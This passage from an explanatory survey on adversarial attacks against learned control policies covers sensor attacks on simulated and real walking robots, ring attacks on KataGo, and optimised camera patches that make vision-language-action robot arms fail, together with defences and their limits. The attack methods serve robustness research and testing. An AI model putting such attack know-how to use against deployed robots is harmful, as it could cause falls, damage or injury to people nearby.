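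The penalty works much better than the bound suggests. In Pong, an attack of one brightness step per pixel cut an ordinary policy's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21, while a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21. That attack treated each screen separately, but on the simulated robots, attackers trained over whole episodes did more damage to the penalised policies than earlier attacks. The penalised two-legged walker scored 3,668 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,908 under the trained attacker.

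Too strong a penalty makes the policy sluggish. At the highest setting tested, the hopper's reward without an attack fell to 1,436, less than half its usual level. Engineers normally find the right strength by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead let the training algorithm strengthen the penalty when the policy's worst-case reward is below a required level and weaken it when the reward meets that level.

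### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training, the most successful defence for image classifiers, failed badly when researchers first applied it to robots. Zhang and colleagues attacked a hopper's observations in half of its training steps, and its reward when not under attack fell from 3,168 to 174. When they attacked every step, it fell to 6. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such training is difficult because the effects of an attack accumulate over an episode. A strong attack can make the task impossible and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while the policy learns little from a weak one.

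Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the policy and a whole-episode attacker in turns, so that both improved together. They also gave the policy a memory of past observations, and in the best version they added the smoothness penalty. Each cell of the table shows the reward without attack, followed by the lowest reward under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Training against step-by-step attacks | Smoothness penalty | Trained attacker, memory and penalty |
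|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 2,755 / 291 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,058 / 733 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 3,469 / −672 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on every robot, but attacks still reduced its reward by 16% to 46%. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that a policy trained this way may adapt to the kind of attacker it met in training. Training with a stronger kind of attacker gave broader protection.

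### Choosing actions cautiously

A controller can change how it uses the network's estimates without changing the network itself. In pessimistic Q-learning, the controller lists every true state that fits its observations and actions so far. It finds each action's lowest estimated value across those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If one action is worth 10 in one possible state and −100 in another, and a second action is worth 3 in both, it takes the second.

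Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, used two small grid worlds and a simulated cart that balances a pole to test whether the protection comes from the training or from this rule. Most of the protection came from the rule. Policies that collected their experience under attack but then acted on the highest ordinary estimate did about as badly under attack as policies with no defence. The rule needs a search at every step, and their version needs a model of the environment's dynamics. On one of the grids, the rule made the policy overcautious when nobody was attacking.

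Filters that clean up the observation need fewer resources. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task. Some common filters did more harm than the attacks, while averaging the last few observations consistently did well. But the attacks worked one step at a time, and the software computed them against the policy without its filter. An attacker who shifts three readings in a row by the same amount also shifts their average by that amount. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on policies with learned world models, notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers test it.

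### Guarantees from added noise

None of these defences provides a useful guarantee about total reward. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such a guarantee by adding random noise to every observation before it reaches the policy. The guarantee covers attackers who adapt during the episode and concentrate their attacks on critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong.

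The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. If the changes at each step have lengths d₁, d₂ and so on, then √(d₁² + d₂² + …) may not exceed B. Suppose the noisy policy reaches a target reward with probability p when nobody attacks. Under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The proof shows that, in the worst case, the attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget out. Spending all of it on one number in the first step is just as harmful, and this only shifts a normal distribution by B. With p = 99%, the guarantee is 91% for B = σ and 63% for B = 2σ.

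Engineers can estimate p by running the noisy policy many times. For Pong and the pole-balancing cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the average reward that undefended policies achieved under a practical attack. *CROP* (2021) uses similar noise to certify individual actions as well as total reward.

However, the budget is small for long tasks. The attacks on the hopper could change each of its 11 readings by 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, that requires B = 0.075 × √11,000 ≈ 7.9, although the readings typically vary by only about 1. Noise strong enough to cover this attack would mask the readings. The guarantee also assumes that the policy later runs in the same world in which the engineer estimated p.

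### Repairing the Go program

Developers have worked most persistently on repairing Go programs. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

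In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested newer versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups, and that this rule fails on large rings.

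| Defence | Newly trained attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
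| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence stopped the attacks it had trained on and increased the computation needed to find new ones, especially when the program searched more. None withstood a newly trained attacker. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent. It also found a ring attack, although it had never seen the earlier rounds. The transformer's result shows that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

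Nine rounds were too few to cover even this one family of attacks. More rounds would take a lot of computation, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. A search that needs less computation might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which a multi-player policy fails.

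### Whether games say anything about machines

None of these experiments involved a physical robot, which is a fair objection to them. The attackers practised for millions of steps against a frozen copy of their victim, which would not be possible with a real robot. Those that altered observations could change every sensor reading at once, to any value within the limit. Simulators simplify friction and contact, so a policy may fall in simulation for reasons that don't exist outside it. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

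The objection is strongest against the robot results and weakest against the Go results. KataGo is a finished product that people use, and a person successfully carried out the attack on it in ordinary games, using legal moves. Go should also have been easy to defend. As Tseng and colleagues point out, the program is far stronger than any human, an attacker has few options at each turn, and training consists of playing against an opponent. Playing Go well also doesn't conflict with resisting attacks, whereas accuracy and robustness may conflict in image classification.

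The Go results are good evidence that a policy can be strong on average and still weak in the worst case. A robot that has walked a thousand kilometres without falling may still have a weakness that nobody has looked for. Likewise, a robot's defence has not been seriously tested if it has faced only old attacks, or attacks chosen without regard to their later effects. Both points depend on how policies learn and how feedback loops work, not on the details of a simulator.

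The simulation numbers don't carry over to physical robots, and only measurements on hardware can show how an attack would affect one. A limit of 0.075 on a simulated reading doesn't establish how wrong a real joint sensor can be, or whether several sensors could err together in the harmful direction. Motor delays and sensor noise may disrupt a carefully timed attack, or they may leave the robot less able to recover from it. A lost reward of 2,000 points could mean a slower walk or a broken leg.

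## A walking robot toppled by small sensor errors and steering commands

In 2024, Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich took an attack of this kind from simulation to a physical robot. They attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, whose controller had already helped win an international robotics competition.

### The controller and its record

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe the controller in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. The controller is a neural network with 341 inputs, 48 of which give the commanded speed and the state of the robot's body, such as its tilt and joint angles. Another 208 are terrain heights from a map that the robot builds with laser scanners or depth cameras, and the remaining 85 record recent joint movements and the timing of each leg's step. Fifty times a second, the network adjusts the stepping rhythm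 of the four legs and the target angles of the twelve joints.

Training took place in simulation, in two stages. First, reinforcement learning produced a teacher policy that received exact information no real robot has, including ground friction and the forces on its body. Then a student policy learned to copy the teacher's actions from noisy readings like those from the real robot's sensors. As in DAgger, the student controlled the simulated robot during this stage. The student also has a memory and a learned gate that limits how much the terrain map influences its actions. When the researchers covered the real robot's sensors, it bumped into the first stair and then climbed the stairs.

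The competition was the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robots had to find objects in an unknown underground course with one human supervisor and very limited communications (*ArtPlanner*, 2023). Team CERBERUS brought four ANYmals to the final and won it on 23 September 2021 (*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, 2022). Miki and colleagues report that the robots covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall. A robot using the same controller also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling. If the risk is the same on every metre, 3.9 kilometres without a fall is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one fall every 1.3 kilometres.

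### Domain randomisation

The controller's robustness was supposed to come largely from domain randomisation, a training method that varies the simulator's settings at random. If ξ stands for the settings in one episode and J(θ, ξ) for the expected total reward of a policy with parameters θ, training solves

maximise over θ the average over ξ of J(θ, ξ).

Developers train a policy on thousands of slightly different simulated robots in the hope that it will also cope with the real one. For ANYmal, the simulator varied the masses of the body and legs and the starting pose, pushed the body, and occasionally made the feet slippery. It also corrupted the terrain map. In 60% of the student's episodes the map had ordinary noise, and in 30% it had large offsets, as when a foot sinks into snow. In the remaining 10% the noise was so strong that the map contained no useful information.

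Engineers can't easily do without randomisation in training. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained without it survived about as often in simulation as those trained with it. When they controlled the real bicycle, however, strong vibrations made it fall at once.

But the formula maximises an average, and random draws rarely produce a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only after a particular sequence of 20 pushes, and the simulator picks left or right at random for each push. That sequence occurs about once in a million attempts, too rarely to affect the average. Shi and colleagues tested this by training a policy in simulation with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An attacker with the same 100-newton limit still toppled the robot, although the policy withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without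 random pushes.

### Searching for a fall

The attacker is a second network that receives the same observations as the walking policy and acts as often. It is trained with reinforcement learning, like the attackers trained over whole episodes in the previous section. Against the competition controller, it could alter speed commands, the orientation estimate and the forces on the feet.

| What the attacker changes | Limit |
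|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Estimated orientation (roll, pitch and yaw) | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet, which the policy cannot observe | ±15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit of 3°. The researchers added no errors to the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are almost exact. But a robot has to estimate its orientation from noisy motion sensors, and the estimate can be visibly wrong.

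Shi and colleagues tried the obvious reward for the attacker, the negative of the policy's own reward, and the robot never fell. Most of a walking policy's reward depends on things such as speed and motor effort, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly. A fall ends the episode, after which the policy receives no more penalties. If the policy scores −1 for each step of bad walking and 0 after a fall, the attacker scores more by keeping the robot on its feet.

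They therefore gave the attacker a reward of its own. To find falls, it received at each step

−1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ω₁² + ω₂²) + 5·Σ ReLU(|τ|/τ_max − 1).

The −1 is a penalty for every step the robot survives. The value g rises from −1 as the body tips over, ω₁ and ω₂ are its roll and pitch speeds, and the sum counts joint torques τ that exceed their limits τ_max. The attacker failed without the survival penalty. It still succeeded without the terms for tipping and shaking, or without the torque term, but took almost three times as long to train.

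An unconstrained attacker of this kind jumps between the extremes of its range, which real sensor errors don't do. The researchers penalised a large Lipschitz constant in the attacker's network to keep its errors smooth, much as others penalise sharp changes in a policy.

### What brought the robot down

Shi and colleagues first tried the method on a much simpler simulated policy, which had only the 48 body inputs and walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The attacker could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the robot's weight. For comparison, they ran four standard tests with the same force limit: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions, and short impacts. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker succeeded every time.

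People did not do much better than the standard tests. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick, using pushes and false commands. Three succeeded, with the robot surviving on average between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. A trained attacker limited to five updates a second and given no joint readings needed 1.38 seconds. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the attacker had trained for far longer than five minutes. But engineers often look for weaknesses by pushing a robot and watching, and this result suggests they would miss most of them.

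The competition policy was harder to topple. Within the limits, false commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet each failed to topple it alone, but any two of them together succeeded. Since nobody can reproduce the computed foot forces on a real robot, the hardware test combined false commands with orientation errors. With errors of up to 3°, the real ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground, and the researchers triggered an early stop to protect it. With errors scaled down to 2°, it stayed up. Both results matched the simulator's predictions.

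The researchers tested stairs only in simulation, where the attacker first turned the robot towards the edge and then toppled it. They also toppled a simulated robot of another make, the Unitree A1, whose controller calculated its movements from a physics model instead of using a learned policy. A feedback controller can therefore have such weaknesses without containing a neural network.

The search can also measure robustness. Shi and colleagues trained attackers that were given their force limit, then lowered the limit until the simulated robot stayed up. The smallest force range that caused a fall was narrowest for a policy trained without randomisation, wider with randomisation, and widest after further training against an attacker. Standard pushes that never cause a fall can't rank policies like this. But as with the robust accuracy of image classifiers, a stronger attack could lower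 the measured value. Each attacker also tends to converge on a single strategy, but by changing the reward, the researchers found other failures, in which the body hit a front leg or a knee motor exceeded its torque limit.

### Repair and a second attack

Shi and colleagues repaired the competition policy by training it further, with the attacker replacing random disturbances 5% of the time. Using the attacker more often can make a policy overcautious, because the attacker topples the robot so easily that the policy learns mainly to avoid risk. A newly trained attacker could not topple the robot under the repaired policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On hardware, the robot withstood the new attacks while an operator also disturbed it. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance under the original policy.

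The repair cost little. Across four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s.

In the simpler example, a new attack did beat the repaired policy. The first attacker could push sideways in only one direction, and the repair made the robot resist those pushes. When the researchers allowed pushes from both sides, a second attacker toppled it from the other side. This isn't surprising, since they had left the gap on purpose, but it shows how narrow a repair can be. The repaired competition policy may have gaps too. Its attackers never altered the 208 terrain heights, which Shi and colleagues think are probably vulnerable.

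### Could it happen by chance?

The errors are realistic in size, even if no robot would ever meet such a sequence outside a laboratory. When the researchers compared ANYmal's orientation estimate with a motion-capture system, the error peaked at almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and such errors usually grow on rough or slippery ground. Errors of up to 3° toppled the robot, while errors of up to 2° did not, so the policy had no margin beyond the errors its own estimator makes.

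The timing of the attack is harder to defend as realistic. The attacker chose each error in response to the robot's state and coordinated it with false commands that could swing from full speed forwards to full speed backwards in 0.4 seconds. An operator can move a joystick that fast, but would rarely do so repeatedly at the worst moments. But real errors aren't independent random draws either. A foot slip disturbs the robot and can mislead the estimator at the same time, so large errors may be most common when the robot is least stable.

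Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation non-negligible, but they did not measure how often these sequences occur naturally, and the frequency is still unknown. The robot's record suggests that they are rare. Whether they are rare enough depends on how far the robots walk in total. If one occurs every 10,000 kilometres, a single robot may never encounter one, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each walk 10 kilometres a day would average one fall a day. To estimate the frequency, engineers would need long recordings of estimator errors and commands from robots at work, which they could replay in simulation.

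If training against worst cases reduces failures in ordinary use, that is indirect evidence that the weaknesses mattered there. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested whether it does so on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their attacker could alter observations, joint commands and motor strength, but was penalised for each step on which it did so. It therefore learned to act only at vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. In simulation, the policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under this attacker.

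On real ground, with nobody attacking, the robot attempted each terrain 20 times with each policy.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Training against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Altogether, failures fell from 36 in 100 attempts to 10. The differences on gravel, sand and grass are three or four attempts each and could be chance, but those on slopes and stairs are too large to attribute easily to chance.

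### Later tests on real machines

Engineers can also focus training on dangerous situations without using an attacker. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at ANYbotics, which develops ANYmal, trained a network to predict how much future harm a situation will lead to, using a safety measure that counts events such as shin collisions. They then trained the walking policy more often on the terrains and random disturbances for which the network predicted the most harm. On a real staircase, the company's standard policy completed 49 of 50 trips up and down, but hit a shin in 33 of them. The new policy completed all 50 without hitting a shin.

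In another test, ANYmal crossed a 25 cm step. Shin collisions fell to 10.7 per 100 crossings, from 29.0 under a scheme that favoured the terrains on which the policy was improving fastest. The safety cost did not count foot contacts, and foot scuffs rose from 14.3 to 29.0. On the staircase, foot scuffs had also fallen, so the effect on contacts outside the cost is unpredictable.

A simulator predicts a drone's crashes less accurately when it leaves out errors that cause them. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in April 2025. A small network converts the drone's estimated position and motion directly into motor commands. The team flew each of its networks 100 times in simulation, varying every physical parameter by up to 30%. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated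 crash rates were less accurate. The simulator did not properly model errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images, which caused some of the real crashes. Simulators can also leave out other racers. *On Your Own* (2025) found that its drone flew very consistently alone but was much more vulnerable than a human pilot when sharing the track.

A simulator can produce failures that the real robot doesn't have and miss ones that it does. Testing only on hardware is slow and can break the robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches to search for speed commands that a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, follows badly. The search used 2,000 simulated runs and only 30 tests of the target robot. The method fitted a statistical model to the target tests and gave the simulator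 more influence where its results agreed with that model. It also favoured commands unlike those already tested. About 60% of the commands it chose led to failures, compared with 50% for a rival method, and 20% led to severe failures, of which the rival found none. These figures come from only two repetitions, so the 10-point difference means little, though the difference in severe failures is more interesting.

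Randomisation also relies on corrupted readings still containing some information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, deal with readings that contain none, such as those from a covered or dazzled depth camera. They train a teacher policy both with and without terrain data, and a student policy that learns to estimate how uncertain its picture of the terrain is. A gate blocks the visual signal completely when a reliability score drops below 0.5 and readmits it only when the score reaches 0.8, which keeps the gate from switching rapidly on and off. In simulations with severe image corruption, the robot completed 95% to 100% of runs, depending on the terrain. It completed 73% to 96% without the gate and the uncertainty estimate, and none when the teacher had trained only with terrain data. A real Go2 also stayed stable with its camera covered or under strong light. The simulated comparison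 included only slopes, stairs and rough ground. It left out gaps because the robot has to see a gap to prepare to jump it.

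## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs arm movements. It is designed for work such as tidying a kitchen, where a robot arm has to recognise many kinds of object and carry out requests in ordinary language. Researchers have tested VLAs on both ordinary changes of scene and deliberate attacks, often with the same tasks.

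### From an image and an instruction to a movement

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that leading VLAs commonly share. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A language encoder also turns each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers. A large network then processes all these lists as one sequence and produces an action.

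The action is usually seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes it. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, picks each number from a fixed set of values, much as a language model picks the next word. Its successor OpenVLA-OFT outputs chunks of eight actions and executes 20 actions per second, so it uses a new image every 0.4 seconds. Another widely used model, π0, generates chunks of actions much as a diffusion policy does. All three learned to control arms largely by imitating recordings, so they can suffer from compounding error.

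Before training on robot recordings, the large network learned from images and text on the web. Robot recordings are far scarcer than web data and might show only one kind of bottle, while web pictures show thousands. If pretraining has taught the network that all of these are bottles, a policy that can grasp one kind should also be able to grasp others. But web pictures contain no arm movements, so the network can learn how far the arm must reach for an object at a given place in the image only from the robot recordings.

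### Tests that repeat the training tasks

The usual test of a VLA is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks take several steps. Many models complete more than 90% of the test runs.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO benchmark's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. They built versions with different objects, object positions, instructions, goals or surroundings. When objects started in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 completed none of the tasks in the Goal set, and a newer model, π0.5, completed 38%.

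In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created a larger set of 10,030 variants that cover seven kinds of change: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, and the layout of the objects. π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but only 13.8% of the variants with a changed viewpoint and 6.0% of those with a changed starting pose. Some drop is expected because some of the changes are large. For example, the camera may move by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance.

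### Which changes still hurt in late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) reported that a version of ABot-M0 trained only on the original LIBERO tasks completed 96.75% of those tasks and 80.03% of the variants. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared eight models also trained only on the original tasks. Scores on the variants ranged from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 77.3% for their own model, which reuses internal computations from earlier successful runs.

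The table shows success rates on the variants for each kind of change. The third column is for the OpenVLA-OFT model, and the fourth is for the same model after Fei and colleagues trained it further on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes.

| Kind of change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
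| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.8% |
| Wording of instruction | 23.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| All variants | 15.6% | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

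For ABot-M0, changes to the viewpoint and starting pose make up 31% of the variants but 58% of the failures. Changes to lighting and background lower its success rate by less than three percentage points. This is roughly consistent with pretraining helping with how things look but not with where the arm has to go. However, OpenVLA also had web pretraining and completed only 8.1% of the variants with changed lighting.

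Fei and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. OpenVLA uses only an outside camera, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less under new lighting. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both cameras blacked out, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Training on the varied recordings nearly solved the viewpoint problem for OpenVLA-OFT. The recordings came from the same software as the test variants, so changed viewpoints were no longer outside the training distribution. The same training raised success with changed starting poses by less than nine points. An arm that starts elsewhere may pass through positions that few recordings cover, where errors can compound. ABot-M0 succeeded twice as often with changed starting poses, without training on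 any varied recordings. A separate network gives it information about the scene's geometry, which may help, but Ma and colleagues caution that the scores by category do not establish causes.

Real kitchens also change in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes and found that its success rate was consistently lower than the separate effects of the two changes would predict.

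### Whether the models memorised their movements

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high scores on LIBERO come largely from memorised movements and scene layouts. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The arm's movement barely changed when they replaced the instruction with random letters. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when given one instruction to do both.

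Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as with the original one on the Object tasks, but much worse on the Long tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the arm still tended to fetch the original object. The high scores for reworded instructions in the table therefore don't show that the models understand language well, because a policy can ignore the instruction and still complete the task if the scene alone reveals what the task is.

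The camera images clearly guided the arm's movements, but not in a way that carried over to new object positions. Blacking out both cameras had a substantial effect even though the instruction still identified the task, which would not have happened if the arm had simply been replaying a recording. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on several models.

Suppose a bottle always stands within 1 cm of the same spot in the training recordings, and the gripper opens wide enough to tolerate an error of 3 cm. A policy that always reaches for the spot succeeds every time, and so does one that reaches for the bottle. Training on these recordings does little to favour the second policy, and both score the same on the standard test. If the bottle is moved 20 cm, the first policy still reaches for the old spot and misses.

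The early collapse is therefore strong evidence of overgeneralisation from recordings that hardly varied, but weaker evidence that such networks can't learn to locate objects. π0.5, which had more varied training data, tolerated shifts about twice as large as OpenVLA and π0 did before its success also fell to zero. ABot-M0 completed 79.1% of the variants with a changed layout, although some of these only added objects without moving the target.

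### Patches in the camera's view

Most visual attacks on VLAs use an adversarial patch, a patterned area that the attacker optimises to make the policy fail. The patch can contain any colours but can cover only a limited area, often about 5% of the image. A person can easily see it, unlike the changes that fool image classifiers.

A patch is also an unfamiliar object, so it can make a policy fail even if nobody has optimised it. Testing a random pattern of the same size in the same place separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of optimisation. Liu, Lin and colleagues reported such a test in simulation in *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026). They optimised a patch using one policy, FastWAM, whose weights they had, and tested it on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Each policy attempted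 400 runs of the LIBERO tasks under each condition, with the patch lying on a surface, usually under or near an object the robot had to handle.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

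The random patch accounts for slightly more than half of FastWAM's 63-point loss. Without this control, the entire loss would have seemed to result from optimising the pattern. The random patch lowered the other policies' scores by only 7 to 17 points, but optimising the pattern lowered them by another 38 to 56.

Keeping a policy's weights secret thus gave little protection, and the patch did more damage to π0 than to the policy it was made for. The damage also depended on where the patch was placed. At three fixed spots on the table, chosen without regard to the objects, the same patch left success rates between 50% and 91%.

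How VLAs rank in resisting patches depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues made a separate patch for each of three models, using that model's own encoders. Under these attacks, OpenVLA failed every time, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 35% of runs and π0 in 54%. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 resisted best because its pretraining included wrist-camera images. Under the patch made by Liu and colleagues, however, π0 did much worse than OpenVLA-OFT. The two groups also placed their patches differently, so neither ranking establishes which model is more robust.

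### Failures that continue after the patch has gone

Removing a patch does not undo the movements it caused. In simulation, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Patch Removal*) edited a patch into OpenVLA-OFT's camera images, removed it after a while, and let the policy continue the task. When the optimised patch stayed for two seconds after it began to affect the actions, the policy went on to complete 36.2% of the Long tasks, compared with 95.7% after the same time with a random patch.

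To test whether larger errors explained the difference, the researchers also ran the policy without a patch and added errors of the same size as those the attack had caused, but in random directions. The policy recovered in 89.9% of these runs, and in 87.0% when all the errors in a run pointed in one randomly chosen direction. The size and persistence of the errors therefore explain only a small part of the damage. Under attack, the errors apparently pushed the arm in directions that were particularly harmful in its situation, though the experiment doesn't identify what made them so harmful.

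The damage was not physically permanent. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because time ran out. The policy might have completed more of the tasks with unlimited time, but on a real production line a long delay can count as a failure.

### Results on real arms

All the figures so far come from simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, using an 18 by 18 cm printed patch that faced the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. Each rate comes from 50 attempts, so drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

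Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm instead of a flat patch. They chose the pattern in simulation, without access to the models' weights. On a real two-armed robot, the ball reduced average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT, another VLA.

Neither study reports a control with a random patch or a plain ball on the real robot, so part of each drop may come from having any strange object in view. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a random patch lowered OpenVLA's average success from 75% to 53%. A similar loss on the real arm would still leave most of the drop from 72% to 12% unexplained. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot.

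These experiments show that the effect persists with printed attacks, real lighting and real cameras. They provide little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, because the researchers chose the tasks and controlled what the cameras could see.

### What defences have gained

Compressing or blurring each image before it reaches the policy does little to stop the attack. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the attack caused failure in 81.0% of runs with neither defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring.

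Retraining helps more. Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's vision encoder so that it produced nearly the same output for an image with or without an adversarial patch, while its response to ordinary images stayed the same. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO groups. The first optimised patch comes from the kind of attack used in the retraining, and the other two from different attacks.

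| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Optimised, same attack as in retraining | 0% | 34.2% |
| Optimised to distort action values | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Optimised to misdirect the gripper | 2.6% | 38.6% |

Retraining almost eliminated the harm from random patches, with little loss of ordinary performance. Under attack, however, the retrained model's success rate stayed far below normal and depended heavily on the task. Against the first attack, the model completed 61% of the Spatial tasks but only 9% of the Long ones. A longer task gives the patch more time to cause an error that the policy can't correct.

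Wu and colleagues compared ways of retraining OpenVLA-OFT and varied how soon the retrained policy took over after the attack began to affect the actions. The patch stayed in view throughout.

| Retraining data | Long, takeover after 0.4 s | Long, after 2 s | Goal, after 0.4 s | Goal, after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
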